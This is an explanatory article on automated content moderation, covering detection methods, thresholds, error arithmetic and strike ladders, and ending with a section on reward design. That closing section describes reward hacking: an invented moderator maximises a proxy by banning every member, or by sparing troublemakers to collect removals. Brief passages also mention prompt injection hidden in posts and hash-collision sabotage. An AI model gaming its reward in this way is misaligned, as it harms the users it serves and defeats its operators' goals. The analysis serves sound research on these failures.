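# Reward and rule design for automated moderators of online communities, and how moderation systems fail

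## What an automated moderator does, from detection to penalty

Content moderation enforces an online community's rules by removing posts that break them and restricting or expelling people who keep breaking them. Volunteers and administrators have mostly done this by hand on small forums, while software does much of it on large platforms. An automated moderator is software that checks posts, messages or conduct against rules and can act on the result, for example by deleting a comment or suspending an account. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts from Facebook and Instagram a day, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*.

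The practice is older than either platform. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) traces it to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where heavy spam led some users to try automatic filters. One of these, "Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation", was accidentally released on the network in 1993.

### One post, step by step

Suppose a member of a chess club's group writes "I am going to murder you all tonight" before a tournament. The platform's policy (the written rules that a human or automated moderator must apply) forbids threats of violence. When the post is uploaded, or after another user reports it, a model gives it a score of 0.96, which is an estimate of the probability that it breaks the rule.

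Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system that can then delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human review. To choose a response, such a system compares the model's score with one or more thresholds, the values at which it acts. According to Kayyali's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025), platforms have set up hate speech detection so that a middling score sends a post to a reviewer and only a very high one removes it automatically. If the platform in the example removes posts at 0.95 and refers them to reviewers from 0.70, the chess post is removed before any person has read it. With a removal threshold of 0.97, a reviewer would have seen the name of the group and probably left the post alone.

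A platform can therefore become stricter or more lenient overnight without retraining its model. Meta did something similar in early 2025, when it raised the thresholds of its automated systems to reduce mistaken removals, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Platforms can also treat the same post differently depending on who wrote it. *Common Automation Models*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes "allowlists" that protect news outlets, politicians or big brands from automatic action, or that require a higher standard of review before any penalty. Meta ran such a programme, called XCheck. In 2021 the company's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, criticised Meta for withholding relevant information about how the programme worked.

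After a removal, the platform should tell the user what happened and why. Around 2019, New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* found that these notices often did not meaningfully explain which rule the user had broken.

The chess player may also receive a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards a later penalty. A platform can remove a post without adding a strike. When YouTube sent its reviewers home in 2020, it let software remove more videos, but it issued no strike for a removal that no person had reviewed unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) presents this as a way to limit the disruption to creators. A creator could lose a video by mistake, but the mistake usually brought them no closer to a ban.

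The last stage is the appeal. Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users contest removals, reduced visibility, withheld payments, loss of the service and the suspension or closure of an account. Much also depends on who hears the appeal. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it makes no equally specific commitment for single posts.

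Meta also trains its models on reviewers' decisions, so correcting the decision on the chess post could make similar jokes less likely to be wrongly removed. A wrong removal that nobody appeals or audits produces no such correction.

### Four ways of detecting a violation

**Keyword rules** compare text with a list of forbidden words or patterns. A rule against "murder" would catch the chess post, but also a news report about a trial. Gorwa and colleagues give the classic example of a false match, in which a rule finds a swear word inside a harmless word such as "association". Programmers can fix that case with a better pattern, but they cannot easily write a pattern that accounts for context. Users also learn which words are forbidden and misspell them to avoid detection. The method is cheap and quick, and TSPA considers it best for rules that are simple and clear. It can also check for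 things other than words, such as links to known scams or the email addresses and devices of banned users.

**Similarity matching** compares an upload's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a match bank, which stores the hashes of known forbidden material. Platforms use perceptual hashes, which software computes from features a viewer would notice, such as shapes and corners, so that similar images get similar hashes. An ordinary cryptographic hash would miss edited copies, because changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. After a gunman livestreamed the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to a bank that it shared with other companies. According to Facebook figures reported by Gorwa and colleagues, users tried to upload the video at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, and Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2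 million of those attempts, letting some 300,000 copies through.

Accepting near matches can remove legitimate posts. Meta gives an example with three images: a piece of false health information, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a copy in which two changed words make the headline true. A loose match removes all three, while a strict one misses the screenshot. Fingerprint matching also cannot separate a terrorist group's propaganda from a human rights archive's copy of the same footage. TSPA adds a risk of sabotage, since an attacker can sometimes craft an innocent-looking file whose hash matches that of banned material, then trick other people into posting it.

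**Trained classifiers** can score material that nobody has seen before. People label a large set of posts "abusive" or "not abusive", and training adjusts a model until its outputs approximate those labels. Image classifiers are trained the same way and can make odd mistakes. Facebook's system once mistook photographs of onions for nude body parts. Classifiers also inherit the disagreements of the people who labelled the data, and they are slow to follow a change in the rules because a platform can seldom afford to relabel its old data (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-as-Prompt*).

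**Language models reading a policy** remove the need for most of that labelling. In what Palla and colleagues at Spotify call policy-as-prompt, the operator gives a general-purpose language model the written policy as an instruction and asks it to judge a post. If the policy read "no threats of violence; obvious jokes and talk about games are allowed", the model might well allow the chess player's post. The method can still produce a score. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the input *q* combines a task instruction, the policy and the content. The model returns a label, a written line of reasoning and the score P(*y* = 1 | *q*), which is the probability of the label "violation" given that input.

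Changing a rule now means editing a sentence, but the verdicts depend on the exact wording. Even small changes of format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter them, and Palla and colleagues note that there is no longer a large set of labelled examples to average out the effect of a badly phrased rule. Users can also hide instructions to the model inside their posts (prompt injection). For reasons like these, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) judges the method too unstable to rely on alone.

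In practice, platforms combine the methods. Kayyali notes that by January 2025 Meta was already using language models to reassess some posts before acting on them.

### Actions, and the difference between content and conduct

The available actions run roughly from light to heavy:

- a label on the post, or a warning screen that readers must click through
- demotion, so that fewer people see the post
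- blocking the post in one country only
- removal
- loss of advertising income or other payments
- loss of a feature for a time, such as commenting or live video
- temporary suspension of the account
- a permanent ban

A penalty ladder is the sequence of sanctions that strikes trigger, from a warning to a permanent ban. In 2021, for instance, a strike on YouTube blocked a user from uploading for seven days. A permanent ban differs in kind from the lighter penalties because it removes all of the account's permitted posts and may shut the person out of the company's other services. Escalation, in which a penalty becomes heavier or reaches further than the rule's authors intended, does the most damage at this level.

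Most of the examples so far concern content, where the moderator decides whether a single item breaks a rule. Judging conduct is different because the violation may lie in a pattern of behaviour over time. A hundred friendly messages to a hundred strangers may be spam even if each one is harmless, and a fake celebrity account may never post anything offensive. TSPA describes software that groups similar accounts without judging them, so that reviewers can look into unusually large clusters. Meta uses profile details and posting patterns to find impersonators.

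The two tasks overlap more than the distinction suggests. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* is for judging one item, but it includes the user's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. This context would help the chess player, whose other posts are presumably about chess. But if the system also had access to past strikes, a mistaken one might make the next harmless post look worse. New America warns that automating this kind of background check can deepen bias against particular groups.

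### Counting errors

An automated moderator makes a false positive when it treats a permitted post or innocent account as breaking the rules, and a false negative when it leaves a violation alone. The table shows an invented day on a small platform.

| | Breaks the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 90 (false positives) | 250 |
| Left alone | 40 (false negatives) | 9,710 | 9,750 |
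| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all posts that break a rule, is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, is 160 of 250, or 64%. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator flags, is 160 of 200, or 80%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the moderator then flags only the posts with the highest scores.

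Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 98.7% here, but a moderator that never flagged anything would reach 98%. Kayyali cautions that a company boasting of a "99% accurate" system could mean any of these measures. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which means a precision of 80 to 90%, leaving aside large spam attacks. That estimate doesn't measure recall. Neither does the company's claim to find more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it, since the total excludes violations that nobody found.

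Filling in the table also requires knowing which posts actually break the rules. Most studies rely on human labels for this, and New America notes that the labelers have their own biases and opinions.

### Who writes the rules

On Facebook or YouTube, a company writes one policy for everyone, but the rules still have several authors. Palla and colleagues describe a hierarchy of documents, from platform-wide principles down to detailed guidelines for the people who label examples. Traditionally, policy experts wrote the guidelines and machine-learning teams turned them into working systems, with limited contact between the two. Governments also put pressure on platforms. Gorwa and colleagues argue that laws with very short takedown deadlines, such as Germany's NetzDG, effectively force platforms to automate.

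On other platforms, volunteers write the rules for their own communities. Reddit relies heavily on this arrangement, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, noted in 2020. Reddit's volunteers can also configure automated tools themselves. Policy-as-prompt would seem to suit them, since it requires no data and no engineers. But their control would be incomplete, because a language model is supposed to follow moderation instructions only where they agree with the layers of instruction that come before them, as *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* explains.

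### From emergency measure to permanent practice

Platforms were already using automated moderation before the Covid-19 pandemic, which expanded its use. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. In March 2020, as the pandemic emptied offices, YouTube announced that automated systems would "temporarily" remove some content without human review. Facebook and Twitter also turned to automation. YouTube's removals more than doubled in the first full quarter after the change. In the EFF post *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, York and McSherry (2020) urged the companies to commit publicly to restoring human review and warned that emergency measures often outlast the emergency. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) concluded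 that these measures had done so.

EFF, which campaigns for free expression, gives no figure for how much human review returned after 2020, but Meta's later course fits its account. Language models took over about half of the company's human review requests in 2025, and Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting. In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which employees described "skeleton teams" and wrongful removals, with particular trouble in languages other than English. Both accounts could be right, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse.

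### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study automated moderators in several ways, each suited to different questions. Theoretical work derives the best threshold or penalty under stated assumptions, which may not hold on a real platform. Training experiments show what a model learns from a given reward (the number that training pushes it to increase), usually in a much simplified setting. Laboratory tests measure how often a model's verdicts agree with labelled answers, but they don't include users trying to get around the rules unless the researchers add them.

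Field experiments change the moderation for some users or posts and compare them with the rest. They give the best evidence of cause and effect, though typically for one platform and a limited period. Long observation of communities like Wikipedia and Reddit shows how people adapt to automated tools over years, but it mixes the tools' effects with those of other changes during that time. Platforms' published figures cover far more decisions than any researcher could examine, but the company chooses what to count, and a measure such as the reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn) leaves out users who didn't appeal. Incident reports can establish that a particular failure happened and sometimes how, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because people don't report correct decisions.

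## What theory says about thresholds, rare offences and repeated penalties

A moderator deciding whether to remove a post can make two mistakes, and they seldom do equal harm. Decision theory converts the difference into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the post breaks the rules, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because removal is a mistake only if the post is permitted. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Removal is at least as cheap when

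(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The derivation appears in Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008), which draws on Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

Suppose that missing a violation does 4 units of harm and wrongly removing a post does 1. The platform should then remove any post whose probability of being a violation is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20, including some posts that are probably fine. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

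A platform should set a separate threshold for each penalty. Suppose a wrongful permanent ban carries a loss of 50, while leaving a violation up still carries a loss of 4. The threshold for a ban is then 50 / (50 + 4), or about 0.93, so a post with a 60% chance of breaking the rules should be removed, but its author should not be banned. If the platform also banned users at the removal threshold, then at *p* = 0.20 each ban would carry an expected loss of 40, compared with 0.8 for doing nothing.

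A platform can also send a post to a human reviewer. If a review counts as a loss of 0.3 and the reviewer is always right, the platform should leave a post alone when the probability of a violation is below 0.075, remove it automatically when the probability is above 0.70, and send everything in between to a person. For bans the upper limit rises to 0.994, so a person should review almost every ban first.

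The weight given to each error is a value judgement, and it varies from case to case, since a threat that twelve people see does less harm than one that a million see. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) replaces these weights with two limits that someone still has to choose, one on the share of hateful posts that the system allows and one on the share of harmless posts that it flags. Its method then picks the pair of thresholds that meets both limits and sends the fewest posts to review.

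Fixed thresholds also ignore the length of the review queue. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. They propose sending a post to review only if the total expected harm of deciding automatically, over the time people will see the post, outweighs the delay to other posts. Their rule estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their model, the average loss under this rule grows with the square root of how long posts stay in view, rather than in direct proportion to that time, as it does when relying only on software or only on people.

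### When a score is not a probability

The formula works only if scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 96% of the posts with a score of 0.96 break the rules. The chess player's joke scored 0.96, which is above even the ban threshold. But suppose the model's developers calibrated it on a collection in which half the posts were violations, while on the platform only 0.5% are. Elkan proves how to correct for this. A score of 0.96 means odds of 24 to 1. Multiplying by the platform's odds of 0.005 to 0.995 gives about 0.12 to 1, or a probability of 11%, which is too low even for removal. The correction assumes that violations and permitted posts on the platform each resemble those in the collection, so that only the proportions differ.

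Language models are also overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine models built to screen users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. Even for the best models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.4 percentage points on requests and 11.4 on answers.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, later tested six general-purpose open models from 2023 and 2024 and found that all six were also overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the difference between a model's raw scores for its two possible answers by a single fitted number, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This makes the model's confidence less extreme but doesn't change the order of the posts, so a model that ranks jokes above threats will still do so.

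Whether confidence is useful for sorting cases depends on the model. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), which drew its cases from six communities, one model was right 69.5% of the time overall and 84.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.8. Its confidence was that high in just under half the cases. Another model's confidence often did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

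An operator using policy-as-prompt can write the threshold into the instruction ("remove only if you are 93% sure"), but the model may not follow it. The nearest evidence comes from question answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models that were told to answer only above a stated probability of being right. When the prompt also offered the reply "I abstain", raising the stated probability from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they abstained by less than one percentage point. Earlier work that Moon reviews found that larger models respond more, though not exactly as instructed. Applying the threshold in ordinary code, outside the model, guarantees that a stricter threshold never produces more answers. But a calibration fitted on one set of questions transferred poorly to another, so a platform would need to recalibrate for its own posts.

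### Rare offences

If 0.5% of a platform's million posts break the rules, a moderator with 90% recall correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 violations. If its false positive rate (the share of permitted posts that it flags) is 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,950 of the 995,000 permitted posts. Its precision is then 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31%, so more than two flags in three are mistakes even though the moderator handles 99% of permitted posts correctly.

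| Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 100% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |

When offences are rare, perfect recall barely raises the share of flags that are correct, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate raises it substantially. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also worried that people who receive mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore them. A reviewer who sees mostly harmless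 posts may similarly become careless.

A moderator with low precision can still be useful if the penalty is light enough. With the figures used above, the million posts would produce 20,000 units of harm without moderation and 11,950 with it, of which 9,950 come from wrong removals and 2,000 from the 500 missed violations. But if every flag led to a permanent ban, and each post came from a different account, the wrongful bans alone would produce 497,500 units of harm, about 25 times as much as having no moderation.

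The best choice of model also depends on how rare harmful content is. Hu compared models on a combined score for misses and false alarms at different rates of harmful content. When no more than 5% of content was harmful, a model that missed 54% of harmful items did best because it raised comparatively few false alarms. That model still flagged about 10% of the harmless items in the test. If only 0.5% of content were harmful and a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, a model with these error rates would be worse than no moderator. Its false alarm rate on ordinary posts might well be lower, because researchers had chosen some of the harmless test items to provoke false alarms.

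### How strikes add up

Strikes seem to protect users from errors, since nobody loses an account over one bad decision. How much they protect depends on how often an innocent person posts. Suppose a user makes 1,000 permitted posts a year, each false positive adds a strike, and five strikes bring a ban. If the errors are independent, the number of wrongful strikes closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. Writing λ for the expected number of strikes, the probability of a ban is

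P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

A false positive rate of 0.1% gives λ = 1, and about 0.37% of innocent users lose their accounts within the year. Doubling the false positive rate to 0.2% gives λ = 2 and raises that share to about 5.3%, about 14 times as high.

The number of users who lose their accounts therefore depends on how errors are distributed as well as on the average false positive rate. If half the users face a false positive rate of 0.2% and the other half face none, the platform's average is still 0.1%, but about 2.6% of all users lose their accounts, seven times as many as when everyone faces the same rate.

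Errors tend to fall on particular people. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers read the tweets that their model scored as most hateful. On average across languages, 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% were offensive but did not attack a protected group, so people who merely swear a lot would receive most of the false positives. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) compared the five largest language groups on a short-video platform and found that errors in the group with the weakest results leaned towards false positives, with a false positive rate of 13.2% on the test set.

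The basic calculation also assumes that strikes never expire and appeals never succeed. The next table relaxes or changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Banned at a 0.1% false positive rate | Banned at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no expiry, no successful appeals | 0.37% | 5.3% |
| The count returns to zero every three months | 0.003% | 0.07% |
| Appeals cancel half of all wrongful strikes before they count | 0.02% | 0.37% |
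| Three years without expiry | 18% | 72% |
| Wrongful strikes arrive five at a time | 18% | 33% |

Expiry matters more than appeals here, and it also protects people who never appeal. The last row concerns whether errors are independent. Someone who uploads an album of similar photographs may receive five strikes for one mistake, and the ladder offers no protection. A platform can prevent this by counting all violations found on one day as a single strike. Very active users are also at risk. At a 0.1% error rate, someone who posts 5,000 times a year has λ = 5 and a 56% chance of a ban.

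A ban policy also has its own base rate, the share of accounts that belong to persistent offenders. For example, a community might have 100,000 accounts, of which 1% belong to people who earn ten strikes a year and the rest belong to innocent users who post 1,000 times a year. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ban at the first strike would remove nearly all the offenders, but also some 62,600 innocent users. Waiting for five strikes would remove 971 offenders and about 360 innocent users, so 73% of the bans would be right, still below the 93% required by the cost formula. If the false positive rate were 0.2%, only 16% of the bans at five strikes would be right.

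The speed at which an account collects strikes also helps show whether it belongs to an offender. In the same model, an account that reaches its fifth strike within a month has a 99.8% chance of being an offender's, while one that reaches it on the last day of the year has an 11% chance. Old and widely spaced strikes are therefore weak evidence, which is a reason beyond leniency to let strikes expire. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies related reasoning to computer security. Hackers are so rare among users that one alarm is weak evidence against the person who set it off, but ignoring alarms would make the detector pointless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

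### The case for gradual penalties, and its limits

In a simple economic account of crime, an offence is not worth committing if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain, so penalties must be harsh where detection is unlikely. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how communities manage shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reports that long-lasting communities tended to use graduated sanctions, which start small and increase depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. The first sanction was often too small to deter anyone making the economic calculation.

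Ostrom argues that the first sanction works mainly by giving people information. The offender may have broken the rule by mistake or in a difficult moment. They learn from a token penalty that others noticed, which makes detection next time seem more likely, and that the community still trusts them. Other members see that the rule is still enforced and that they are not foolish to follow it.

This fits the arithmetic of errors. A warning does little harm to an innocent user, so a platform can issue one on weaker evidence than a ban requires. But Ostrom's communities differed from a large platform in important ways. Most people affected by the rules could help change them, the monitors were users or answered to them, and disputes went to quick, cheap local hearings. She argued that such features reinforce one another. In a count in the same chapter, 24 of 33 studies moderately or strongly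 supported her eight principles, but the count covers the principles as a set, mostly for natural resources, and doesn't isolate the effect of graduated sanctions.

Kiesler, Kraut, Resnick and Kittur applied the idea of graduated sanctions to online communities in a chapter of *Building Successful Online Communities*, the book by Resnick, Kraut and colleagues (2011). *OC Kraut Design Claims*, a list of the book's propositions, says that graduated sanctions make punishment more legitimate and therefore more effective, and that they make it more likely that someone will apply a sanction at all. The second claim applies less to software, because it depends on people's reluctance to punish. The chapter also ties legitimacy to consistent criteria and a chance to argue one's case, so a system of graduated sanctions that penalises people without hearing them would lose part of the benefit.

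The Integrity Institute's *Escalating penalties* argues that the method works well on people who don't know they are doing wrong, such as newcomers, provided that each penalty comes with an explanation. It objects that people who do know the rules can learn how much the lower steps allow and stay just below the serious penalties. If strikes expire every three months and the fifth brings a ban, such a person can commit four detected violations every quarter indefinitely without being banned.

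Weak detection makes the ladder even slower. By the fifth strike, an offender has committed an average of 5 / recall violations, which is about 5.6 at 90% recall and 50 at 10%. That may be tolerable for spam, but it plainly isn't for an account that approaches children or organises violence. The cost formula also supports banning such an account on weaker evidence, because raising the cost of leaving it active from 4 to 500 lowers the ban threshold from 0.93 to 50 / 550, or 0.09.

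Taken literally, that result implies that a platform should permanently ban people accused of the worst offences even when they are probably innocent. A better approach is to suspend the account at once and reserve the permanent ban for a confirmed violation. The suspension does limited harm if a person reviews the case within hours, and the low threshold then applies to a penalty that the platform can undo. The argument depends on prompt review, because a suspension that nobody reviews is in effect a permanent ban.

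Even a permanent ban contains a bad actor only if it is hard to return under another account or the person doesn't realise that the ban exists, according to *OC Kraut Design Claims*. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) describes how some people reform after a first block, while others offend again or leave. The strike calculation above counts only bans, so it misses the innocent users who leave after one or two wrongful penalties.

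### Learning only from what was flagged

The discussion so far has assumed fixed error rates, but a moderator that trains on its own past decisions can change them. Suppose it removes 100 harmless chess jokes about murder, ten users appeal, and eight win. If the platform stores every other removal as a confirmed violation, the next training set will contain 92 jokes labelled "threat" and eight labelled "permitted". The new model will make the same mistake with more confidence, and fewer people may appeal.

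Missed violations can lead to further misses that are harder to notice. If reviewers see only posts above a certain score, they never see a new slang term that scores low, so the model never receives a label marking the term as abusive. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in child protection, where an agency learns how a case turned out only if its staff chose to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated that situation, and every method that learned from the observed outcomes performed worse than it had with complete data.

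Reviewing unflagged posts at random would catch some missed violations, but they are so rare that the sample would have to be large. In the million-post example, the moderator leaves 985,550 posts alone, of which 500 are violations. A random sample of 1,000 of these posts would contain half a violation on average. Reviewers could instead sample more heavily where misses seem likely and weight each reviewed post to correct for its chance of selection. For example, a post with a 1 in 50 chance of review would count as 50 posts.

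Lykouris and Weng show that a system can keep misclassifying a type of post that it rarely sends to a person if it chooses reviews only by the error each might prevent on the post itself. That criterion leaves out the label's value for classifying later posts of the same type. Their algorithm therefore reserves some reviews for learning. Posts of a type that the system may be misclassifying can enter a separate queue that gets priority but holds only one post at a time, which limits the reviewer time spent on learning.

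*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident about posts on which people disagree more. It may be most confident about satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, which people argue about most. If reviewers were sent only the posts about which the model is least confident, they would then never see these.

The short-video platform's procedure guards against some of this. The system accepts its own labels only when a score is very high or very low, and people label the rest. Staff check a sample of the accepted labels at the same rate as labels made by people, and corrections from appeals go back into training. This should catch confident mistakes, as long as the people checking do not defer to the model.

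### What has to be measured

We can't use these calculations to estimate how many people a real platform wrongly bans, because the inputs are invented and the outputs are very sensitive to them. A random audit of the social network Bluesky shows how hard it is to measure the inputs. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), people judged 1,000 randomly chosen posts and found 27 unsafe. Ten of these were of a kind that Bluesky's automated labels are supposed to cover, and the labels had caught six of them. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

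The audit found no false positives among the other 973 posts, which by the usual statistical rule is compatible with any false positive rate up to about 0.3%. If every label counted as a strike, the model with five strikes and 1,000 posts a year would then predict wrongful bans for anywhere from none to 18% of innocent users. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take a random sample of more than 10,000 permitted posts, plus another sample of about that size for each language or group of users that might be receiving a disproportionate share of the errors.

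## What a moderator learns from the reward it is given

A designer who sets thresholds and penalties by hand knows roughly what the moderator will do with them. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses a numerical reward, and a training process searches for a strategy that earns a high reward, which may be one the designer never considered. An invented community of 100 members illustrates how this can happen.

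Suppose an online community has 95 ordinary members and five troublemakers. Each week, an ordinary member posts 10 good messages and 0.1 violations, while a troublemaker posts 6 good messages and 4 violations. An automated moderator has data on each member's posting rates and can ban any account. It removes every violation, but only after other members have read it. The people who run the community would give up 10 good messages to prevent one violation.

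| What the moderator does | Good messages a week | Violations posted, then removed | Good messages − 10 × violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans nobody | 980 | 29.5 | 685 |
| Bans the five troublemakers | 950 | 9.5 | 855 |
| Bans everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a moderator is rewarded for keeping violations low, its best strategy is to ban everyone, because an empty forum has no violations. If it is rewarded for each removal, it does best by not banning even the troublemakers, since they supply 20 of the 29.5 removals each week and banning them would cut the reward by about two-thirds. If nobody checks whether the removals were correct, the moderator gets an even higher reward by removing all 1,009.5 messages.

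A more sensible reward is the number of good messages minus *w* times the number of violations, where *w* is the number of good messages worth giving up to prevent one violation. Each week, an ordinary member adds 10 − 0.1*w* to this reward and a troublemaker adds 6 − 4*w*. The moderator gains by banning anyone whose contribution is negative, so it bans nobody when *w* is below 1.5, only the troublemakers when *w* is between 1.5 and 100, and everyone when *w* is above 100.

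That range would be narrower in practice, because real communities also contain people who fall between the two groups. Someone who posts 20 good messages and 2 violations a week has a break-even weight of 10, so they would stay if *w* = 8 and be removed if *w* = 12.

The moderator would also have to count violations with an imperfect detector. If the detector catches every violation but wrongly flags 10% of good messages, an ordinary member appears to post 9 good messages and 1.1 violations a week. Their break-even weight falls from 100 to about 8, so a moderator trained with *w* = 10 would ban the whole community.

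### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of AI safety research, lists it as a source of reward hacking. A designer picks a target that correlates well with the real task, and the correlation breaks down when a system optimises the target strongly.

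Suppose the moderator in the invented community is rewarded for fewer violations and bans accounts in order from worst to best. The first five bans each raise the community's value by 34, from 685 to 855 in total. The next 95 each lower it by 9, until it reaches zero. The reward rises with every ban, so someone who watched only the first five would conclude that the reward was working well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that Goodhart's law held across a wide range of simulated environments.

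Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the value of a strategy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its value under the proxy, the reward actually used in training. The two rewards are hackable if there are strategies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the real result worse. For example, if the proxy is a low number of violations, this happens when a moderator goes from banning only the troublemakers (π′) to banning everyone (π).

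A reward can sometimes leave something out without harm. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for the attic alone does, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. An omission is safe only if the things left out, taken together, matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

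According to the paper's main theorem, if a system can choose any strategy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all strategies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every strategy the same score. Suppose the true weight in the invented community is 10 but the designers use 20. The proxy scores are then 390 for banning nobody, 760 for banning the troublemakers and 0 for banning everyone, which is the same order as the true values.

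Another strategy bans only the troublemakers with probability 0.7 and everyone with probability 0.3. Compared with banning nobody, it has a better expected proxy score (532) but a worse true value (598.5 instead of 685).

According to a second theorem, some useful unhackable proxy always exists when the system has only a finite list of strategies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs one more condition to exclude a degenerate case.

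The definition is strict, since it counts any possible step in the wrong direction. With a weight of 20, the best strategy is still to ban only the troublemakers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the strategy that maximizes it does worse, by the true reward, than some reference strategy, such as current practice. If the reference is banning nobody, the reward with a weight of 20 isn't hackable, but the reward for few violations is. The reward for removals isn't hackable in this sense either, because it leaves the community exactly as it was, but the platform would gain nothing from the training.

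Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always harm the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites earlier results in which the outcome depends on how common extreme values are in the goal compared with the gap between the goal and the proxy.

### A cost, a cap or a human reviewer

Designers who notice that a moderator rewarded for few violations bans too many people may add a penalty for each ban. Banning an ordinary member prevents 0.1 violations a week, and banning a troublemaker prevents 4. If training counts the results of a single week, a penalty of 1 per ban stops the moderator from banning ordinary members, but it still bans troublemakers. If training counts a whole year, banning an ordinary member prevents 5.2 violations, so the moderator bans ordinary members despite the penalty. A penalty of 10 would protect them if training counted up to 100 weeks.

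A penalty for each week that a ban lasts solves this problem, and any penalty between 0.1 and 4 would work. But this penalizes the member's absence, which the reward with *w* already does by counting the good messages that the community loses.

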